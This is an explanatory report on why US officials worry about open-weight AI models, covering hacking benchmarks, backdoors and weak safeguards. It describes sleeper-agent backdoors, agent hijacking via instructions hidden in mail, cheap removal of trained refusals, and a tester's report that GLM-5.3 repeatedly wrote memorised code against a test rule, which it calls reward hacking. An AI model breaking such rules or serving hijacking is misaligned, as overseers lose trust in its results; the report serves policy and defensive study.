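# Why US officials worry about open-weight AI models: hacking ability, backdoors and security weaknesses

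## What is an open-weight model, and what are officials afraid of?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Most of the strongest ones come from China. DeepSeek publishes models under its own name, Moonshot AI the Kimi series, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) the GLM series, and Alibaba the Qwen series. During 2025 and 2026, many American companies adopted these models, and officials in Washington began to warn about them. They fear that hackers can use such a model without being monitored, that a Chinese developer could hide something harmful in one, and that building on one makes a company easier to attack.

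### Weights, open and closed

To run a language model, software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication by the model's weights. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are numbers that training adjusted repeatedly until the predictions became useful. They hold everything the model has learned, including its tendency to refuse some requests.

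Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes, so running K3 takes hardware that few households own. Other open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

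The weights of a closed model stay with its developer. People who use Claude or ChatGPT exchange text with a server that the developer controls, so the developer can filter that traffic, watch it for abuse and ban accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned the accounts and reported them. Anthropic could do this only because the requests passed through its own systems. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that using an open-weight model is like taking a helper home, whereas with a closed model a company controls your dealings with the helper. Hedlin points out that there is no way to recall a model once people have downloaded it.

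People often call these models "open source". Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes the term as an imprecise shorthand because developers usually keep their training data and code to themselves. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that open weights let anyone with the right equipment run a model, while a true open-source release, with data and code, lets them build a similar one. Usage varies, and CBS News counts Kimi as both based only on its published source code. The difference matters for security. A programmer can read ordinary software's source code line by line to look for something that should not be there, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way. Without the training data, an inspector also cannot check what the developer taught the model.

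Nor does "open-weight" mean "Chinese". OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have all published weights too.

### Three ways to use the same Chinese model

A US company that wants to use a DeepSeek model, for example, can use DeepSeek's own app or connect its software to DeepSeek's servers. It can also pay an American cloud company that has downloaded the weights and offers the model as a service. Or it can download the weights and run the model itself on machines it owns or rents, which is called self-hosting. The model's answers may be much the same in each case, but who can read the prompts and who can stop a user from misusing the model will differ.

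| Way of using the model | Who sees prompts and answers | Who controls the safeguards | Can the maker cut the user off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's own app or service | The maker | The maker | Yes |
| A US cloud host | The host | The host | No |
| Self-hosting | The user alone | The user, who can remove them | No |

The fear that American data will end up in China belongs in the top row. When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products in July 2026, one of its reasons was that users' prompts and the model's answers travel to servers in China, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. That happens with DeepSeek's own service, but it need not happen when the same weights run on a server in Virginia. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues more generally that safety depends on who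 owns and operates the server, not on who made the model, as Semafor reported. That seems right for data, and it is one reason companies like self-hosting, which keeps proprietary information on systems they control.

Only some of a developer's safeguards come with an open-weight model. The refusals trained into the model are part of its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too. Filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply when someone else hosts the model. An American host can add its own versions of these, and American authorities can pressure it to do so if it doesn't. People who self-host decide which safeguards to have.

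Some products do not fit into one row. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A programmer who picked Composer 2 was therefore using an American product built on Chinese weights. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), which spent seven months investigating American firms' use of Chinese models, consider this a danger in itself. Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products that never disclose where it came from. The chairmen argue that tracing those copies is much harder than finding a Huawei radio on a cell tower.

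### Who attacks whom

In this debate, "security risk" covers three different worries, which are easiest to tell apart by who the attacker is and who gets hurt.

Misuse means that the person running the model attacks somebody else. For example, a criminal could download the weights, remove the model's refusals and use it to look for flaws in a hospital's network. The hospital may never have used the model or even heard of it. The developer takes no part in the attack, so the danger to the hospital depends on how good the model is at hacking, not on whether the developer is in Hangzhou or California.

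A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a situation. The model's maker, or someone who tampers with the file before it reaches the user, could use a backdoor to attack the user. A coding model could, for example, write sound programs for everybody except defence contractors and slip a flaw into theirs. Officials and researchers call such models "sleeper agents". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Rogin and Frankel in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that the potential for sleeper agents exists, which is a weaker claim than saying that anyone has found one.

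An ordinary weakness requires no bad faith by the developer. The model is easy to fool, and an outsider exploits that to attack the user. Suppose a company lets a model read its incoming mail and act on it. A stranger sends a message with instructions buried in the text, and the model follows them and sends out confidential files. This is called agent hijacking. It can happen to closed models too, so the question is whether open-weight models are more vulnerable.

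The damage that a backdoor or a hijacking can do depends a lot on the software around the model. A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when somebody connects it to software, called a "harness", that lets it open files or run programs. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the harness. A hijacked agent with full access to a company's servers can do far more damage than a hijacked chatbot that can only give bad answers.

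A remedy for one of these worries may do nothing for the others:

- Banning Chinese models from government computers protects the government against a Chinese backdoor. Criminals with their own copies carry on as before.
- Replacing Chinese models with American open-weight ones also deals with Chinese developers' backdoors, but it gives hackers another free model, perhaps a better one.
- Running the weights on a machine with no internet connection limits what a backdoor or a hijacked agent can leak. A hacker who self-hosts to attack others will simply leave the connection on.
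- Training a model to be more cautious works well only if the person holding the weights wants it to be cautious. A company that fears hijacking does. A criminal wants the caution gone and is free to remove it.

This also helps make sense of some arguments that seem to contradict each other. McGuire told Rogin and Frankel that the problem with Chinese open-source models is that they are Chinese, not that they are open-source. That position is reasonable for backdoors but fails for misuse, because a criminal gains just as much from an equally capable American model. Sacks's point about servers has a similar limit. Moving the weights to an American server keeps the prompts out of China, but it doesn't remove any backdoor in the weights.

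Officials often raise these worries together without separating them. DHS's notice on DeepSeek cited the transfer of sensitive data to China and warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. The notice combines three concerns that would each need different evidence: where the service sends data, whether someone sabotaged the models, and whether they were poorly built. The House inquiry covered both open-weight Chinese models and those that companies use through the developer's servers from the start, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

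Officials also object to propaganda, American dependence on Chinese technology, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. These issues matter a great deal to policy, but they don't involve breaking into computers.

### Who speaks for the United States

No single agency is in charge of the question. The main bodies are these:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and publishes what it finds. It sits inside the standards agency NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department.
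- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. An executive order of June 2026 gave it, CISA and NIST the job of setting up a classified process to define which AI systems count as "covered frontier models".
- DHS looks after the security of civilian agencies. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to defend their networks, advises the operators of critical infrastructure, and is overseeing the removal of DeepSeek.
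- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on technology.
- The Commerce Department controls exports and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US firms may not supply with certain goods without a licence. Zhipu is on it.
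- The Treasury can impose sanctions. The June order also put it in charge of a voluntary security review for the leading AI developers, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the administration's response to distillation.
- Congress can investigate, legislate and control spending. The two House committees have done the most here.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Its main charge is that six Chinese firms copied capabilities from American models on a large scale. People sometimes cite it as if it were about dangerous models, but the victims it describes are American AI companies, and a user of the resulting models could be perfectly safe.

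These bodies disagree, sometimes openly. Rogin and Frankel's sources said that Bessent and Kratsios favoured a harsher line on Chinese AI, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more open to keeping it available. Lutnick's department had earlier circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models. The Hindustan Times, citing Axios, reported that the administration dropped them because some officials thought so much regulation would slow American innovation. In the same dispute, David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, accused the biggest closed-model companies of wanting the government to remove their open-source competition.

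On August 4, 2026, White House officials told leading American developers that the new voluntary testing scheme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Cairncross told a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. Other officials were still considering restrictions.

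Members of Congress also disagree about how to handle Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the China committee, told Rogin and Frankel that it would be wrong "to just ban the models" and that a federal agency should test all models, wherever they come from. But both sides want the United States to produce strong open-weight models of its own, and few of the officials in this debate object to open weights in themselves.

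### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

Officials worry partly because American firms now use these models so widely. The best figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to the AI model they choose. In August 2026, 60 percent of the tokens that its US customers requested went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026). Hall reports that seven of the ten models most used by OpenRouter's customers worldwide that month were Chinese and open-weight. Rogin and Frankel found that the Chinese share of OpenRouter's traffic had nearly tripled since January.

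The 60 percent figure is a share of one marketplace, OpenRouter, and nobody has a reliable figure for the American economy as a whole. The House committees warned that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, since a company that hosts a model itself does not appear in OpenRouter's billing records. The data is also biased in the other direction, because developers use routers to shop around and firms that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic are not counted.

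The committees' case studies of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere better explain why companies make this choice. All three told the committees they pick models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when a company buys access from a provider, though Uren notes that the committees did not work out what self-hosting costs. Airbnb said proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility" and open-weight models gave it full flexibility. The firms used the Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Anysphere has since told the committees it will explore phasing them out because of geopolitical risk.

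The other reason is that the models have become good. How good depends on the measure:

| Who measured | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier, across five domains | About 8 months behind |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with American models | Similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | The best open-weight models with the best closed ones since January | 4 months behind on average |

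CAISI based its DeepSeek estimate on its own suite of tests. It judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of that model's release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and includes open-weight models from any country. The four-month and eight-month estimates may differ partly because of the methods used and partly because of the models chosen.

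Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap on some tests but not on others. It scored 57 on a composite index from the firm Artificial Analysis, three points below the top closed American model. It ranked first in front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps) on a leaderboard where people vote for the result they prefer. But on FrontierMath's hardest tier of expert mathematics, it scored about 39 percent, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, suspected that its benchmark scores overstated its ability and guessed that it was six months behind overall, and at least four.

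That lag is short by the standards of government. An ability that an American company keeps behind filters and account checks in spring may be in a file that anyone can download by autumn. General ability is only a rough guide to the danger, since a model can be strong at web design and weak at breaking into networks. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap somewhat longer than Epoch AI's general average.

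## How good are open-weight models at hacking?

By the autumn of 2026, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, could write working attacks on the engine that runs web-page code in Google Chrome. The leading open-weight models of June and July had failed at this. US government testers estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models at hacking. The meaning of such results depends on the tasks testers set and how they define success.

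### How testers measure hacking ability

The simplest tests isolate one skill, such as finding the flaw in a program, breaking a piece of cryptography, or working out what a compiled file does without its source code. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses 70 of these narrow tasks, sorted by the kind of person who could normally solve them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. The model gets five attempts at each task, and its score is its average success rate. Results at the expert level are less reliable than the rest because they come from only eight tasks.

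ExploitBench is about exploits: programs or inputs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 flaws, all from after 2023, in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly. Flaws in V8 are valuable to hackers because the victim may only have to visit a malicious page. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the tester gives the model a copy of V8 that still contains the flaw, together with the patch that fixed it. The model then has to build the most powerful exploit it can, working its way up a ladder:

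1. Reach the faulty code and make the program crash.
2. Read and write parts of memory that should be off limits.
3. Take control of which instruction the program runs next, known as a control-flow hijack.
4. Run any code on the target, known as arbitrary code execution. This is the most severe result.

Sixteen flags mark progress up the ladder. CAISI's score is the percentage of flags that a model captures across all 41 flaws, so a model can score 30 percent without finishing a single attack. The patch also shows the model roughly where the flaw is. ExploitBench therefore measures how well a model attacks known flaws, and a model could do well on it but be poor at finding new ones. Real attackers can still use known flaws by studying a published patch and attacking people who haven't installed it.

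A model that is good at each step of a break-in may still fail to complete the whole sequence. To test for this, UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses planted in them. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and averaged the number of steps it completed.

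This range is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no human defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also made sure that it can be completed.

### CAISI's combined scale

CAISI combines results from several benchmarks into a single score for each model. Its method draws on item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who took different tests. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

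Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with a 50 percent chance at some task has odds of 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10, meaning ten successes for every failure, which is a 10 in 11 chance, or about 91 percent. In general:

new odds = old odds × 10^(extra points ÷ 400)

An extra 200 points multiply the odds of success by the square root of ten, or a little over three, in line with the tripling that CAISI gave in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The effect on the chance of success depends on the model's initial chance. An extra 400 points raise a 10 percent chance to 53 percent, but a 1 percent chance to only 9 percent.

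Testers express an open-weight model's score as a lag by finding a closed model that scored about the same and counting the months between the two release dates. A four-month lag can mean a small or large difference in ability, depending on how fast closed models improved during those months.

### GLM-5.2 shortens the lag

At the end of 2025, open-weight models were well behind closed ones at hacking. In November, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which solved 40 percent of Cybench, an older hacking benchmark. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, solved 49.5 percent, so the best open-weight model on that test was American. In UK AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models.

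Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. It rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at carrying out long tasks on its own, at roughly half the running cost, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). It was weaker at hacking. In CAISI's tests, it scored 21 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 38 percent for Opus 4.8, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April and made available only to trusted organisations. On CAISI's combined hacking scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

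UK AISI reached the same figure with its narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. On the range "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sticking to a long plan. The institute gives the range result less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. The lag of 4 to 7 months that it published covers both kinds of test.

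DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of how much the choice of test matters. On UK AISI's narrow tasks, it was five months behind. In "The Last Ones", it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind in general ability. Someone could make the gap sound short or long by accurately quoting just one of these results.

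The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI's runs on the range cost:

| Model | 100-million-token run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 |

UK AISI also compared prices on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A low price lets an attacker make many attempts, but it helps little with a step the model can't do at all. People who self-host pay for hardware instead, so their costs may be quite different.

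### Kimi K3 gets further, with no complete exploit

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. British and American testers examined it in between, and the results appeared on July 23 as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
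|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution (of 41) | – | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at the lower rungs of the ladder but never reached the top. The leading closed models got there on about half of the flaws. (GLM-5.2's 24 percent is slightly higher than the 21 percent in CAISI's report on that model, so small differences between scores shouldn't carry much weight.)

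K3 completed all 32 steps of the range in one of its ten runs. The testers concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody tells it to and gives it initial access. Four closed models had already finished the range, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). But ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. In a real network, failed attempts could also alert the defenders.

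K3's place on CAISI's combined scale is less certain than that of other models. Its score comes from ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two institutes could run. The other models' scores also draw on tests of other hacking skills. If K3 is unusually weak or strong at writing exploits compared with its other abilities, its combined score is too low or too high.

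Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran K3 on its own hardware. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, covers bounded technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench, and research into flaws in real software. K3 was the first open-weight model with a confirmed success on CyScenarioBench, where no publicly tested model, open or closed, had succeeded as of the end of 2025. On real software, K3 made some progress but had no confirmed success. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers an earlier test by Irregular, in which GLM-5.2 solved three of the bounded tasks but often got no further in the scenarios than scouting the network or an early break-in. Irregular thinks open-weight models mostly know enough about security but are less reliable than closed models, which are better at recovering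 from setbacks and completing long operations.

### GLM-5.3 writes complete exploits

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the further training of an existing base model. Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected. However, Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, so perhaps only the size of the gain was a surprise. Z.ai more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score in two months without building a new base model. Kimi K3 scored much lower despite having nearly four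 times as many weights, so a model's size is a poor guide to its hacking ability.

CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports Z.ai's published comparisons of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a newer restricted model from Anthropic. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 for Mythos 5. In a separate timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

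In late September, Anthropic ran its own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), a difference that chance alone could easily produce. On an internal Anthropic test of attacks on compiled programs, GLM-5.3 achieved full control-flow hijacks in 4 percent of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash achieved none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. GLM-5.3's success rate is low, but it shows that the model can carry out a kind of attack that the other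 two open-weight models could not.

Anthropic's researchers also used the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session, GLM-5.3 worked for about a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several new flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. In another session, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours. This cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of human attention.

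Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells closed models, plans to sell shares to the public, and competes with Z.ai, which is cheaper. That would be a good reason to doubt them if Anthropic were the only source, but CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking in its own assessment on September 17, and Japan's government testers reached a similar result.

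### A setting that hid most of the ability

The Japanese test also shows how easily a tester can underestimate an open-weight model. On October 2, 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that advanced exploit-writing had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this on GLM-5.2, so it repeated the test with GLM-5.3. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the new model scored 0.61 out of 16 points on ExploitBench, compared with 2.80 for the old one.

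The institute then checked the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never submitted an exploit to the grading tool, so it could not earn points. The testers changed three settings in the software around the model, which affected its reasoning mode and how the software fed earlier reasoning back to it. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on eight flaws, seven of them with arbitrary code execution, while Opus 4.8 reached it on one and GLM-5.2 on none. If the institute had stopped after the first attempt, it would have concluded that Z.ai's new model was worse than the old one. It does not know which of the three changes raised the score.

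Testers call this under-elicitation, when a test fails to bring out an ability the model has. UK AISI thinks its figures for open-weight models are probably slightly too low, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance. An attacker with the weights can spend months on tools, prompts and settings, so a low score from a quick test is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

Taken together, the ExploitBench scores look like this:

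| Model | Weights | Share of flags | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | CAISI; Japan's institute |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 33% and 38% | Japan's institute; CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 52% and 54% | Japan's institute; Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Closed, restricted | 57% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | Closed, restricted | 78% | Z.ai |

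The testers used different settings, so only large differences in this table mean much. CAISI's own score for GLM-5.3 was about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61 percent, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each flaw, whereas the Japanese institute made only one. Z.ai had a reason to make its model look good, so it is reassuring that the Japanese institute, which had no such reason, got almost the same result for GLM-5.3.

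### Long attacks, memorised code and broken rules

GLM-5.3 did less well in longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular tested the model on 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios and it completed three at least once. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, built other routes through the network, and coordinated its work across several machines. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model as of late October 2026.

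Closed models did much better in Irregular's other assessments. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. The sets of scenarios were not identical, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the difference is too large to dismiss. It also fits what the testers saw with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, that open-weight models are closer to the frontier in single skills than in whole operations.

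Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 relied heavily on memory. In one test, the company planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which can make a planted change stand out. The rules of that test did not forbid this. Another test did forbid writing out memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so anyway to get the right answer. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting around a restriction to produce the result the tester is looking for.

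Memorisation could inflate the ExploitBench scores too. The flaws are public, and the training data may have included analyses, patches or finished exploits. The Japanese institute could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had memorised solutions or worked them out. Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code, so this doesn't necessarily bias the comparison between open and closed models, but it makes them all look better at finding new flaws than they are. Memorisation cannot explain the browser flaws in Anthropic's session, because nobody had reported them before. For an attacker exploiting a known flaw, it hardly matters whether the model memorised the solution or worked it out.

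A criminal may not care whether a model follows the rules of a test, but a company has more reason to worry if it gives the same model access to its servers and tells it to leave certain files alone.

### Level with Mythos Preview, yet four months behind

Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026, was almost level with Mythos Preview, a closed model from April that had been the most alarming hacking model in the world. The gap between their dates is consistent with CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier.

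The closed models had also improved in those four months. Mythos 5, which news reports often call just "Mythos" and which is easily confused with Mythos Preview, captured 78.0 percent of the ExploitBench flags, compared with 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3. If these scores are treated as chances of capturing a flag, the odds are about 3.5 for Mythos 5 and 1.2 for GLM-5.3, a roughly threefold difference. On a scale built like CAISI's, that would be a lead of about 190 points. Because CAISI combines several benchmarks, this is only a rough illustration of how much ability models can gain in four months when progress is fast.

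Open-weight models' lag behind closed models has changed less than their ability. CAISI estimated the lag at about four months for both GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Over the same two months, open-weight models went from no complete exploits on ExploitBench to dozens in Anthropic's 410 attempts. In July, UK AISI had cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 repeated Mythos Preview's jump in exploit-writing. For defenders, what closed models can do now is probably a better guide to next year's threats than current open-weight scores.

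### What the scores mean for an attacker

CAISI and UK AISI tested the American models with their filters and other system-level safeguards turned off, to measure the most the models can do. This is the right choice for comparing ability, but ordinary customers can't buy those versions. Kumari points out that CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with American models that only vetted users can get. A criminal who couldn't pass the vetting would be choosing between an open-weight model and a closed model with its filters on and its developer monitoring use. The open-weight model may be only slightly behind that closed model or even ahead of it, especially as GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks.

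GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights, and GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, so running either takes some effort. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware argues that running a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. That rules out someone with only a laptop, but probably not a criminal group that can rent servers. The cost of computing should also be compared with the cost of a specialist's time. At Z.ai's prices, the Japanese institute's whole test of 41 flaws would have cost about $680, or less than $17 per flaw.

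A successful exploit on ExploitBench is also usually not enough to attack a person using a real browser, because the testers run V8 by itself. In a real browser, V8 runs inside a sandbox, a barrier meant to contain an attacker who has taken control of the engine. Getting past it usually requires another flaw. GLM-5.3 did combine several flaws in Anthropic's sessions, so the sandbox makes attacks harder but not impossible.

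None of these tests measures uplift, which is how much more harm an attacker can do with a model than without it. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same hacking tasks to two similar groups of people, only one of which has the model, and compare how far each group gets and how long it takes. Uplift could be smaller than the benchmarks suggest, because skilled hackers already have good tools and may have access to other models. It could also be larger, because a person can step in when the model gets stuck. On UK AISI's ranges, for example, a model counts as stalled at a step even if a human might need only a minute to help it past.

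Anthropic's sessions come closest, since a person and the model worked together and the researchers recorded the human time. But the people were security researchers who knew what to ask for and could recognise a promising result, and nobody attempted the same attacks without the model. Twenty minutes of such a person's time is very little for a working browser exploit. The sessions were not designed to show how long a beginner would need, or whether a beginner would succeed at all.

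## Why do safeguards not hold once weights are public?

The only safeguard that comes with a model's published weights is its training to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can remove that training's effect. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals using about $4,400 of computing, and people who don't want to spend that much can download a copy whose refusals someone else has already removed.

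### What ends at release and what travels with the weights

| Safeguard | How it works on a closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model itself declines some requests | Present in every copy, until the holder removes them |
| Input and output filters | Separate software blocks dangerous prompts and answers | Only where a host chooses to run them |
| Monitoring | Staff and software look for abuse in the traffic | The developer sees nothing that happens on other people's machines |
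| Identity checks | The developer decides who may use the model | Anyone can download it |
| Account bans | The developer cuts off an abuser | A self-hosting user has no account to close |
| Later fixes | One change protects the service for all users | Each user decides whether to install the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Copies keep working |

Every safeguard in the table except the first depends on the developer controlling access to the model. A developer that also sells its open-weight model as a service, as Z.ai does, can use all seven safeguards on that service, but a user it bans can download the same model and carry on.

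Closed developers use several safeguards at once because each sometimes fails. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Even when a jailbreak works, a filter that checks the model's answer may block it before the user sees it. A self-hosted copy usually has no safeguard beyond the model's own refusals.

### Why release cannot be undone

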